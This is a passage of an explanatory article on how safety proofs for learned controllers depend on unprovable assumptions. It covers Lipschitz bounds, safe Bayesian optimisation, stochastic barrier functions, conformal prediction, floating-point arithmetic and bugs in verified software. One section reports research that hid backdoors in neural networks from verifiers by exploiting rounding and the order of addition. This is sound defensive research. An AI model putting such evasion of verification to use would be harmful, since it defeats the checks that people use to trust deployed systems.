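Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how many samples a good estimate takes. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the theorem for a cube with sides of length M in d dimensions. It covers functions whose second derivatives never exceed K, which means that the slope itself changes only gradually. Any method that estimates the Lipschitz constant to within ε for all such functions needs at least

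n ≥ (MK / 20ε)ᵈ

exact samples, when distance has its ordinary meaning. With M = 10, K = 10 and ε = 1, this is 5ᵈ, or 25 samples in two dimensions and 244 million in twelve.

Huang and colleagues also devised an estimator that divides the space into cells, fits a flat surface to the samples in each cell and reports the steepest slope. The number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as the lower limit, so no method can improve on that rate. Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. For the closely related task of finding where the slope is steepest under Gaussian noise, the factors rise to about 64 and 65,000.

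These results are consistent with the argument about the ice, because the bound K excludes narrow patches. If K is 8, the braking strength between two readings of 6 taken a metre apart can fall by at most 1. A smooth 10-centimetre patch where the strength drops by 5 would need K to be at least 8,000. But the readings cannot confirm that K is 8, for the same reason they cannot confirm L. The theorem replaces an assumption about how fast the braking strength changes with one about how fast its slope changes, which helps only if the engineers have better grounds for the new assumption.

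Other guarantees hold only with high probability. The 2020 paper *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* estimates L from noisy samples and uses a standard result from learning theory, under which 300 random samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of further samples from the same distribution would violate the estimate. The result limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. An icy patch on a long road could make up far less than 1 per cent of the samples and still cause a crash.

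L can also come from outside the data. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Physics can give a sound value, for example when a motor's maximum torque limits how fast an arm can accelerate. But a constant from a simulator describes the simulator, so the proof again depends on a dynamics model, even if it uses only L from that model.

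### Networks, physical systems and contact

Papers on learned controllers often mention two Lipschitz constants, one for a neural network and one for the physical system. The network's constant needs no assumption about the world, because a program can compute an upper bound from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches distances by at most a factor equal to the matrix's norm. The layer then applies a simple function that never increases distances, such as the one in the ACAS Xu networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The product of the matrix norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

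This bound can be far too high. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. One unit outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs −x when x is negative. The network's output is their sum, |x|, so the true constant is 1. Each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, so the bound, which is their product, is 2. It is too high because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens. Stacking ten copies of this network still gives |x|, but the bound rises to 1,024.

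Huang notes that finding a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Better approximations exist but take more computation. A loose bound makes a proof more conservative but not unsound.

A physical system, such as a vehicle, has no weights to multiply to bound its Lipschitz constant. Engineers can train a network to imitate the vehicle's motion and bound the network's constant instead, but a smooth network may fit every reading taken on the road and still fail to model a patch of ice between them. Applying the network's bound to the vehicle therefore requires a further assumption about how the two differ between samples.

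Some physical systems have no finite L. Suppose a robot's foot descends at 1 metre per second and the controller reads its state every hundredth of a second, so the foot moves 10 millimetres between readings. A foot 10.01 millimetres above the floor at one reading is still moving at 1 metre per second at the next, but a foot 9.99 millimetres above the floor has landed and stopped. The starting heights differ by 0.02 millimetres and the next speeds by 1 metre per second, so L is at least 50,000 in metres and seconds. If the heights were ten times closer together, L would have to be at least 500,000, and the heights can be arbitrarily close.

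The same happens when a gripper touches an object or a vehicle touches a wall. A proof can treat free motion and contact as separate cases, each with its own Lipschitz constant, but the proof then depends on the assumed height of the floor. If that height is wrong by a millimetre, some states are put in the wrong case.

### Function norms in safe Bayesian optimisation

Methods based on Gaussian processes make a similar assumption in a form that is harder to interpret. In the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, the constant B is an upper limit on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions made from a chosen *kernel*. A typical kernel k(x, x′) is a bump of height 1 centred on x′. The functions are weighted sums of these bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

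A single bump of height 10 has norm 10, and so does a row of 100 bumps of height 1 spaced far enough apart not to overlap. The single bump's peak and steepest slope are ten times those of the row. An engineer who knows a function's largest possible value, or how fast it can change, therefore can't work out its norm from that alone. The norm also includes every bump in regions nobody has tested.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what this means for controller tuning. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings in few trials, using a Gaussian process to decide what to try next. The trials often run on a real machine, so every setting tried must be safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with settings already known to be safe. It adds a new setting only if the lower edge of the Gaussian process's uncertainty band, together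 with a Lipschitz constant, implies that its performance will stay above a required minimum.

In theory, engineers calculate the band's scaling factor from the norm bound, as with √β in Prajapat and colleagues' theorem. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The safety theorem does not cover implementations that do this.

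To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. They set the theoretical versions to allow unsafe trials in at most 1 per cent of runs.

| Version | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant factor 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
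| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (exact) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When the norm bound was too low, the average rate of unsafe runs across functions was still below the permitted 1 per cent. But the theorem is supposed to hold for each function separately, and for the worst one 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. Someone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. Doubling the correct bound kept every run safe but prevented two thirds of them from starting.

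Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps with intuition but doesn't give a number. Others approximate it from the function's values at finitely many points, but in general they give only lower bounds. Engineers can't simply pick a very cautious bound either, because without a sense of the norm's scale they can't tell whether a figure such as 20 is high enough.

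Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety argument. It requires a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a trial at setting x with measured performance y, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ the required minimum.

If a trial scores 10, the noise is at most 1, L is 2 and the minimum safe score is 5, then every setting within (10 − 1 − 5)/2 = 2 units of the tested one is safe. This guarantee is deterministic, so it holds in every run, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process is only used to choose among settings that have already passed this check, so a poor kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

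The change replaces a number that users can hardly interpret with one they can discuss. A control engineer may well know how much performance could change when a gain rises by one unit, and control theory has long used assumptions of this kind. But the new guarantee, like the old one, fails if the number is wrong. If the true L in the example is 5, a setting two units away could score as low as 9 − 10 = −1. The experiments did not test what happens when L is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues generated the functions themselves, so they could set L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, finding its steepest slope and adding 10 per cent. They acknowledge that users of a real machine cannot estimate L this way, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

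Later work still uses the norm but tries to estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) presents an algorithm that needs no norm bound in advance and assumes only that the function belongs to the chosen RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe. The earlier work used for comparison had proved only a statistical guarantee for the norm estimate.

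With these algorithms, users no longer have to guess B, but the problem of the icy patch remains. For a typical kernel and any finite set of trials, the RKHS contains a function that is zero at every tested setting and nonzero elsewhere. Adding a million times that function to the true one makes the norm enormous without changing any exact measurement. A proof that the estimate of B is high enough must therefore assume that such functions are impossible or improbable, and the measurements cannot justify either assumption.

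## Determinism, noise and random sampling

The barrier function that Strong and colleagues build from samples relies on the Lipschitz constant and also requires the system to be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real systems depart from this in two ways, which Schoellig and colleagues call *process noise*, such as a gust that changes where the system goes, and *measurement noise*, which changes only the sensor reading. Even the controller's arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run.

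A single inaccurate sensor reading can invalidate the proof. In the earlier example, a corner with W(x⁺) − γW(x) = −0.3 passed because the margin bLc was only 0.2. Suppose the sensor recorded the next state 0.15 away from the true one. W changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the true value at that corner could be as high as −0.15. Adding the margin gives 0.05, which is positive, so a state near the corner may leave the supposed safe set.

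A gust does more damage because it can make two runs with the same starting state and action end 0.1 apart. The system then has no Lipschitz constant, since the outputs differ even though the inputs are identical. Engineers can still repair the proof if they can bound the noise. Let L be the Lipschitz constant in still air, let gusts shift the next state by at most w, and let the sensor err by at most e. The margin then grows from bLc to b(Lc + 2w + e). The gust term is doubled because one gust may have shifted the recorded next state and another may later push the system the opposite way. With e = 0.03, the corner still passes at w = 0.02, where the margin is 0.27, but fails at w = 0.05, where the margin is 0.33.

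Often nobody knows such a limit. Engineers commonly describe noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which assigns some probability to gusts of every size. Samari and colleagues note that research on data-driven proofs is considerably richer for deterministic systems than for stochastic ones.

### Why noise rules out most "safe forever" claims

A hypothetical drone hovers in the middle of a shaft with a wall 1 metre away on either side. Once a second, a gust moves it sideways by a random distance drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The controller then returns it exactly to the centre. The drone hits a wall only if a gust moves it at least five standard deviations, which has probability p = 0.00000057 for each gust. If the gusts are independent, the drone survives n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

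| Time in the shaft | Number of gusts | Chance of survival, standard deviation 20 cm | Chance of survival, standard deviation 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 23% | practically 0 |

After a year the chance of survival is about one in 70 million, even with the weaker gusts. A better controller would not help, because the drone is already in the best possible place when each gust arrives. As long as p is above zero, (1 − p)ⁿ falls towards zero as n grows. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same argument applies to any bounded safe set and any noise without an upper limit, because sooner or later a disturbance will be large enough to push the system out in one step. A useful theorem about such a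 system therefore has to specify a period of time and bound the probability of failure within it.

Specialists have overlooked this problem. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem about systems that move continuously under random noise. According to the theorem, if the average rate of change of the barrier function h is at least −h, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this with a simple example. A number x starts at zero and moves at random with no controller, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. With h = x, the average rate of change is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the set, so the condition holds. Yet at any later moment x is negative with probability one half. The original proof went through a sequence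 of time intervals one by one and wrongly assumed that together they covered all of time. Five other papers had used the theorem before it was refuted.

So and colleagues also found a condition that does give safety with probability 1. The controller must push the system away from the edge with an average strength of about σ²/h, where σ measures the noise. This is 10σ² at h = 0.1 and 100σ² at h = 0.01. It grows without limit towards the edge. If the push grows more slowly, such as 1/√h, there is still some chance that the system will cross the edge. No real motor can meet the condition, because every motor has a maximum force.

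### Certificates that bound a probability

A barrier function for a stochastic system usually limits what happens on average. The central idea is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. A gambler who starts with 10 coins and cannot go into debt has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were 20 per cent, a gambler who planned to stop at 100 would expect to end with at least 20 coins, but in such a game the expected amount cannot exceed the starting 10. Ville's inequality is the general result that a non-negative supermartingale starting at B₀ exceeds a level λ with probability at most B₀/λ.

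To bound the probability that a system becomes unsafe, engineers look for a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises. If B starts at 0.01, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 per cent. The drone in the shaft eventually hits a wall, so no such function can give it a bound below 1. A weaker condition allows the expected value to rise by up to c at each step. The probability of becoming unsafe within K steps is then at most B₀ + cK, where B₀ is the starting value of B.

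The drone shows how much depends on the choice of function. Let x be its distance from the centre in metres and try B = x², which is 1 at the walls. The average of x² after a gust is the square of the standard deviation, 0.2² = 0.04, so c = 0.04 and the bound reaches 1 after 25 seconds, when it becomes useless. Cosner and colleagues prove a bound that behaves better over time. For a barrier function h that never exceeds M, if the expected next value is always at least αh, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

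1 − (h(x₀)/M) × αᴷ.

With h = 1 − x², the drone has M = 1 and α = 0.96, and the bound for one minute is 91 per cent, while the true probability is 0.003 per cent. Cosner and colleagues also found the bound quite conservative in their own simulations. One reason, according to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), is that conditions of this kind use only an average, so they ignore whatever else engineers know about the noise.

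The bound is much tighter if B is instead 1 outside the shaft and 0 inside it. The expected value of this B rises by at most c = p at each step, so the bound for a minute is 60p, which is almost exactly the true figure. But p depends on how often gusts exceed five standard deviations, and hardly anyone has enough data to estimate that. If the standard deviation is really 25 centimetres, c for this function is 110 times higher than the engineers assumed, whereas c for B = x² rises only from 0.04 to 0.0625. A certificate that uses more detail about the noise gives a tighter bound, but the bound is more sensitive to errors in that detail.

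The guarantee also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. Cosner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. A standard filter checks h only at the average next position, which is too optimistic. For the drone, the average position is the centre, where h is 1, but the average of h is 0.96. Their filter subtracts an allowance for this gap. In 50 runs with each controller, the robot left the path less often and strayed less far with their filter than with the standard one. The team estimated the noise from 15 minutes of walking. This noise included both random pushes and the difference between the filter's simple model and the full simulation, and they treated the total as independent draws from one distribution. But the difference between the models depends on what the robot is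 doing, so successive errors may well be in the same direction. If the drone's controller could return it only halfway to the centre, a run of gusts from the left would carry it to the wall even if no single gust was unusually strong.

### Trials without a failure

Engineers can avoid assuming a noise distribution if they have samples from it. Suppose a fixed controller completes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were above ε, the chance of such a clean record would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Choosing N so that this number is at most β gives

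N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε, approximately.

For ε = 0.001 and β = one in a million, ln(1/β) is 13.8 and N is about 13,800. Engineers who see no failures in that many trials can conclude that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand, and the chance that this procedure leads them to a false conclusion is at most one in a million. Reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles N, but reducing ε to one in a billion, with β still at one in a million, raises N to 13.8 billion.

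If engineers repair the controller after a failure, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different controller. The trials also give a weaker guarantee when software uses them to choose a controller or a certificate. If it picks from a million candidates, a bad one is more likely to pass by chance, and N must double to about 27,600 for the same guarantee. The *scenario approach* extends this reasoning to infinitely many candidates. The software looks for a design that works in every sampled scenario, and a theorem bounds the probability that the design fails in a new one.

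Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to barrier functions in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They assume that the equations of motion are known and only the distribution of the disturbance is unknown. A program searches for a barrier function that satisfies the safety condition for every recorded disturbance. The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the family of candidate functions is. If the candidates are weighted sums of m fixed functions, the relevant measure of flexibility is at most m. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β and "approximately" to the tolerated failure probability ε.

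What the bound guarantees depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a single step and ε is 0.001, a controller that takes 20 steps a second could have only a 30 per cent chance of getting through one minute without a failure, because 0.999^1,200 is about 0.30. If a trial is a whole journey, the bound applies to whole journeys, but each trial takes longer. The required number of trials, 13,800, does not depend on how many state variables the system has, because the bound covers only journeys drawn from the same distribution as those in the trials. Certifying a barrier function across a whole region of states is much harder, and the number of samples that *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires for this grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

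### Conformal prediction

A test record with no failures puts an upper bound on how often a system fails. *Conformal prediction* instead estimates how far off a controller's prediction might be, such as a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to plan routes for robots and cars among pedestrians.

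The method starts with a predictor, usually a neural network, and a set of recorded walks that were not used to train it. For each of these calibration walks, a program measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions. It sorts the k resulting errors from smallest to largest and, for a permitted failure rate ε, takes the error in place (k + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as a radius. With 99 walks and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, a new pedestrian will be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position with probability at least 95 per cent.

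The proof is short. If nothing distinguishes the new pedestrian's walk from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95 per cent. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger errors and therefore a larger radius. The premise that nothing distinguishes the new walk is called *exchangeability*. It means that reordering the errors doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

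A safe journey needs correct predictions at many time steps, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure rate among them. If the total is 5 per cent over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25 per cent. With 2,000 calibration walks, the radius is the 1,996th smallest error. The car must keep at least this distance from the predicted position, plus any safety distance the engineers require.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, all the predicted regions held for 498 of 500 test recordings, when the theorem required about 475. In a driving simulator with four pedestrians at a junction, the car came too close in 1 of 100 runs, when the theorem allowed 5. The second experiment did not follow the theorem exactly. The team had too little data to divide the failure rate among all 60 planning steps in a run, so they divided it among 30. They also used the smallest radius they had found for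 each prediction distance, and let the planner relax the safety constraint when no plan satisfied it. The result is encouraging evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem alone would not have guaranteed it.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the situations in the calibration data. Suppose 95 per cent of pedestrians are adults, who walk predictably, and 5 per cent are children, who do not. A radius that contains every adult and misses every child has exactly the required coverage. Engineers can calibrate separately for children if the car can recognise them and there are enough recordings of them. But to get the same coverage in every situation, they would also have to separate day from night, dry roads from wet ones, and every combination of such conditions. Most exact combinations never occur in the data, so without further assumptions no method can give useful coverage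 in every one of them.

The 95 per cent is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a radius. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter form, in which at least 95 per cent of calibration sets must give a radius with the required coverage. For 90 per cent coverage and 1,000 recordings, they take the 939th smallest error, where the ordinary method takes the 901st. Both forms still average over pedestrians, so neither guarantees the required coverage for the children.

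### When people react to the new controller

Exchangeability fails if the new controller changes how people behave. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a cautious car, calculate a small radius from the recordings, and use it to make the car drive faster and closer to people. If some pedestrians respond to this driving by stepping back or hurrying across, their movements no longer resemble the recordings, and the radius may be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change the pedestrians' behaviour. They defend this as approximately true for a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it may fail when a robot comes too close to someone.

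Lindemann returned to the problem with Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and Matni. Their method works in rounds. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe and the plan that goes with it. The car carries out this plan many times, and a program calculates from the recordings the radius q that the plan really needed. The next plan may use a smaller radius than the present one, r, but the radius must exceed q by enough to cover the pedestrians' reaction to the change of plan. The method assumes that this reaction is at most κ times the change in radius. When q is below r, the smallest permitted new radius is

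(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. The radius has fallen by 0.8, so the reaction can add up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the 0.8 that the old plan needed, for a total of 1.2.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and moves away when the car approaches, but the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. The target was 90 per cent coverage, with 1,000 runs in each round. Under the new method, the radius shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. When the radius was kept at its initial value of about 0.54 metres, the pedestrian almost never stayed inside the predicted region for the whole run. Recalculating the radius in each round without allowing for the reaction also brought coverage close to zero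 in the early rounds, though it recovered later. These figures measure wrong predictions rather than collisions, and because the pedestrian steps away from the car, leaving the predicted region is not necessarily dangerous.

The second test had one drone flying among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds while coverage stayed above 90 per cent, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. All the methods compared, including those without the correction, avoided every collision. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and reacted little to changes in the plan. The test therefore supports the claim that the method is efficient, but it cannot show that safety requires the correction. It also used κ = 0.6, which the safety theorem allows, but the proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third.

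The guarantee now assumes that pedestrians' reaction to the car has a known Lipschitz constant, from which engineers calculate κ. This is better than assuming that pedestrians ignore the car, because they do react. But recordings alone cannot establish the constant, just as readings could not for the icy road, and people's reactions may vary less smoothly than road conditions. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a car doing 19 kilometres per hour but waits for one doing 20, and the threshold is sharp, no finite constant exists, as with the robot's foot landing on the floor.

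A more general way to allow for a changed environment is to limit how much any probability can change. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than δ between the trials and deployment. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the *total variation distance*.) Failure is an event, so if its probability is at most ε in the trials, it is at most ε + δ in deployment. If 13,800 failure-free trials give ε = 0.001, and the new controller changes what happens on at most 2 per cent of journeys, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.021. Further trials under the old conditions can reduce the 0.001 but not the 0.02 added by the new controller.

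How people react determines whether δ or a distance in metres is the better measure. Suppose pedestrians at a crossing always walk exactly along a painted line, and with the new controller they all walk 1 centimetre to one side of it. The old and new paths never coincide, so δ is 1 and the bound is vacuous, although adding 1 centimetre to the radius would restore the guarantee. If instead 2 per cent of pedestrians panic and run 10 metres, δ is only 0.02, but a correction in metres would have to add 10 metres to the radius to cover all of them.

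## The arithmetic, code and hardware that run the proved system

Failure-free trials test a controller as it runs, so their results include the effects of rounding errors and software faults. A proof from equations leaves out these effects because it assumes that the program and the onboard chip behave as an ideal controller would.

### Rounded numbers and the order of addition

The network in a proof usually calculates with real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. The network that runs uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number is 16,777,218, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gets 16,777,216 again.

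This rounding means the result of a sum can depend on the order of operations. Evaluating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and a graphics processor splits each sum among many small units before combining their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that the order of addition depends on the hardware, the memory size, the software libraries and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems the order also varies from run to run. Because rounding depends on the order, the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input. A proof about such a system needs a nondeterministic model of both the computer and its environment, such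 as the road.

Rounding errors are normally tiny and matter only when a proof has a small margin. Suppose a network scores the actions "brake" and "coast", each by adding 1,000 products between −1 and 1. In single precision, the worst possible rounding error in each score is about 0.06. If a proof shows that "brake" always scores at least 0.2 higher, rounding cannot change the decision. If the proven margin is only 0.001, the computed scores might favor "coast" when exact arithmetic would favor "brake". Rounding errors mostly cancel, so the actual error is usually far below 0.06, but a proof must cover the worst case.

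### Verified networks that failed

Verifiers also calculate with floating-point numbers, and the early findings concerned mistakes in their arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that many verifiers modelled rounding inaccurately. They studied *robustness*, the property that small changes to an image never change the network's classification of it. They found images that violated a robustness claim that a verifier had reported as proved for an ordinary trained network. They also designed networks that made a different kind of verifier give wrong results.

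Jia and Rinard started from synthetic images, so it was unclear whether the problem affected realistic ones. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that it did, by finding violations close to unaltered images from a standard test set.

Some verifiers rely on optimisation software that makes rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploited these errors to hide a *backdoor*, a part of a network that can change its answers, from a verifier. Verifiers that avoid optimisation software and round their limits outwards at every step resist this attack.

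Szász and two colleagues found a problem that careful rounding does not solve. A verifier may put correct limits on the outputs of the real-number network while the deployed network's outputs fall outside them. The sum above shows how. Many verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range that contains it. If the verifier adds from left to right, it places 16,777,216 + 1 between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves a range from 0 to 2, which covers both possible outputs. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, every step is exact and the range contains only 1, the correct answer for real numbers, but a computer that adds from left to right outputs 0.

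Szász and colleagues proved that such a gap always exists for some sum if the computer may add the terms in any order. To test whether practical verifiers would detect it, they added backdoors to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These backdoors react to the computer's arithmetic instead of to the image. Run with PyTorch, a common software library, on a graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but 0.11 per cent when it received them one at a time.

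The team ran eight published verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition. Four detected a harder one, which the researchers attributed to luck because nothing in those methods ensures detection. None detected the hardest, and none detected a backdoor that depends on whether the computer uses single or double precision. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried, so in that case the verifiers missed a possible failure rather than an observed one. The other backdoors did change the network's answers on ordinary equipment.

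Saboteurs built these networks, and nothing suggests that an honestly trained one would drop from 98 per cent to almost zero because of the batch size. The size of the margin is a good guide to the danger from accidental errors, but not for someone checking a network from a supplier they don't trust, because a backdoor can turn the smallest rounding difference into any behaviour.

### Ways to close the arithmetic gap

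One solution is to keep the order and precision of every operation in the vehicle constant and have the verifier match them exactly. Szász and colleagues also prove that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network. But this makes the safety proof depend on details such as the batch size. An update to a software library could change the order of operations and make the proof inapplicable, even if the network is unchanged.

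If the order is unknown, the verifier needs the smallest and largest results that any order could give. The team suspects that finding them exactly is NP-hard. A cruder limit from numerical analysis is easy to compute. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, rounding each result to the nearest available number, the error is at most

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers above, this is about 4. The true sum is 1, so the computed one must lie between −3 and 5, a range that includes both 0 and 1. The range is much wider than necessary, and in a network with several layers the extra width accumulates. Double precision makes it about 500 million times narrower, which would leave the proof about braking with plenty to spare even at a lead of 0.001.

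Another option is to replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of some small unit. Addition is then exact, and its order makes no difference, unless a total is too large to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but each error has a known limit. The proof must then be about the fixed-point network because, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes, verifiers for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for networks with coarser numbers.

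### Bugs in proved software

The network is only part of the program in a vehicle. Other code reads the sensors, passes numbers to the network and sends the result to the brakes. Researchers have long written machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, so we have evidence of how reliable such proofs have been. A proof's *trusted computing base* is everything it relies on without proving, usually including the specification, the proof checker, the operating system and the hardware.

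*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with such proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and is supposed to give consistent answers even when messages arrive late or servers fail. To look for bugs, the researchers read the code, fed the systems unusual network traffic and file errors, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

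| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs if the operating system sent it a signal |
| Code between proved and unproved parts | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

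The team spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which servers agree on their data. They found none, which is impressive because mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware.

Chapar illustrates how a correct proof can fail to protect a system. Its algorithm assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once, but a few lines of unproved code sent updates between servers by UDP, a basic internet protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could arrive after a newer one and overwrite it, and a single lost message could stop a server from ever showing later changes.

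Most of the bugs were in parts of this kind, which typically contain only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a set of tests for these parts, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Bugs in the verification tools, by contrast, can undermine the proof itself by causing a verifier to accept incorrect programs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had found a similar division in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and a faulty one can make a correct controller unsafe. The team generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

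The team found six cases where CompCert produced wrong code because of errors in the part that reads the program, which had no proof at the time. Two other bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that were too large. Another program rejected these instructions before they could do harm. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no wrong code from the proved steps, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding steps. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some of the operations that had gone wrong.

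### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. Earlier use and testing had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work revealed another 144.

The seL4 developers publish their assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code, and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code were correct. It also assumed that the hardware, including the caches that hold copies of recently used data, works as its manufacturer describes. Another assumption is that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel's data. If a faulty network card does so, the theorem does not apply, even if every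 line of the C code is correct.

Some of these premises have since been proved. Later work showed that the compiled kernel matches the C code on certain ARM processors, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. It still has to assume that the hardware is. Meltdown, an attack published in 2018, lets an ordinary program read protected kernel memory on many Intel processors. It exploits side effects that the processor's official description leaves out, so a proof based on that description cannot rule it out.

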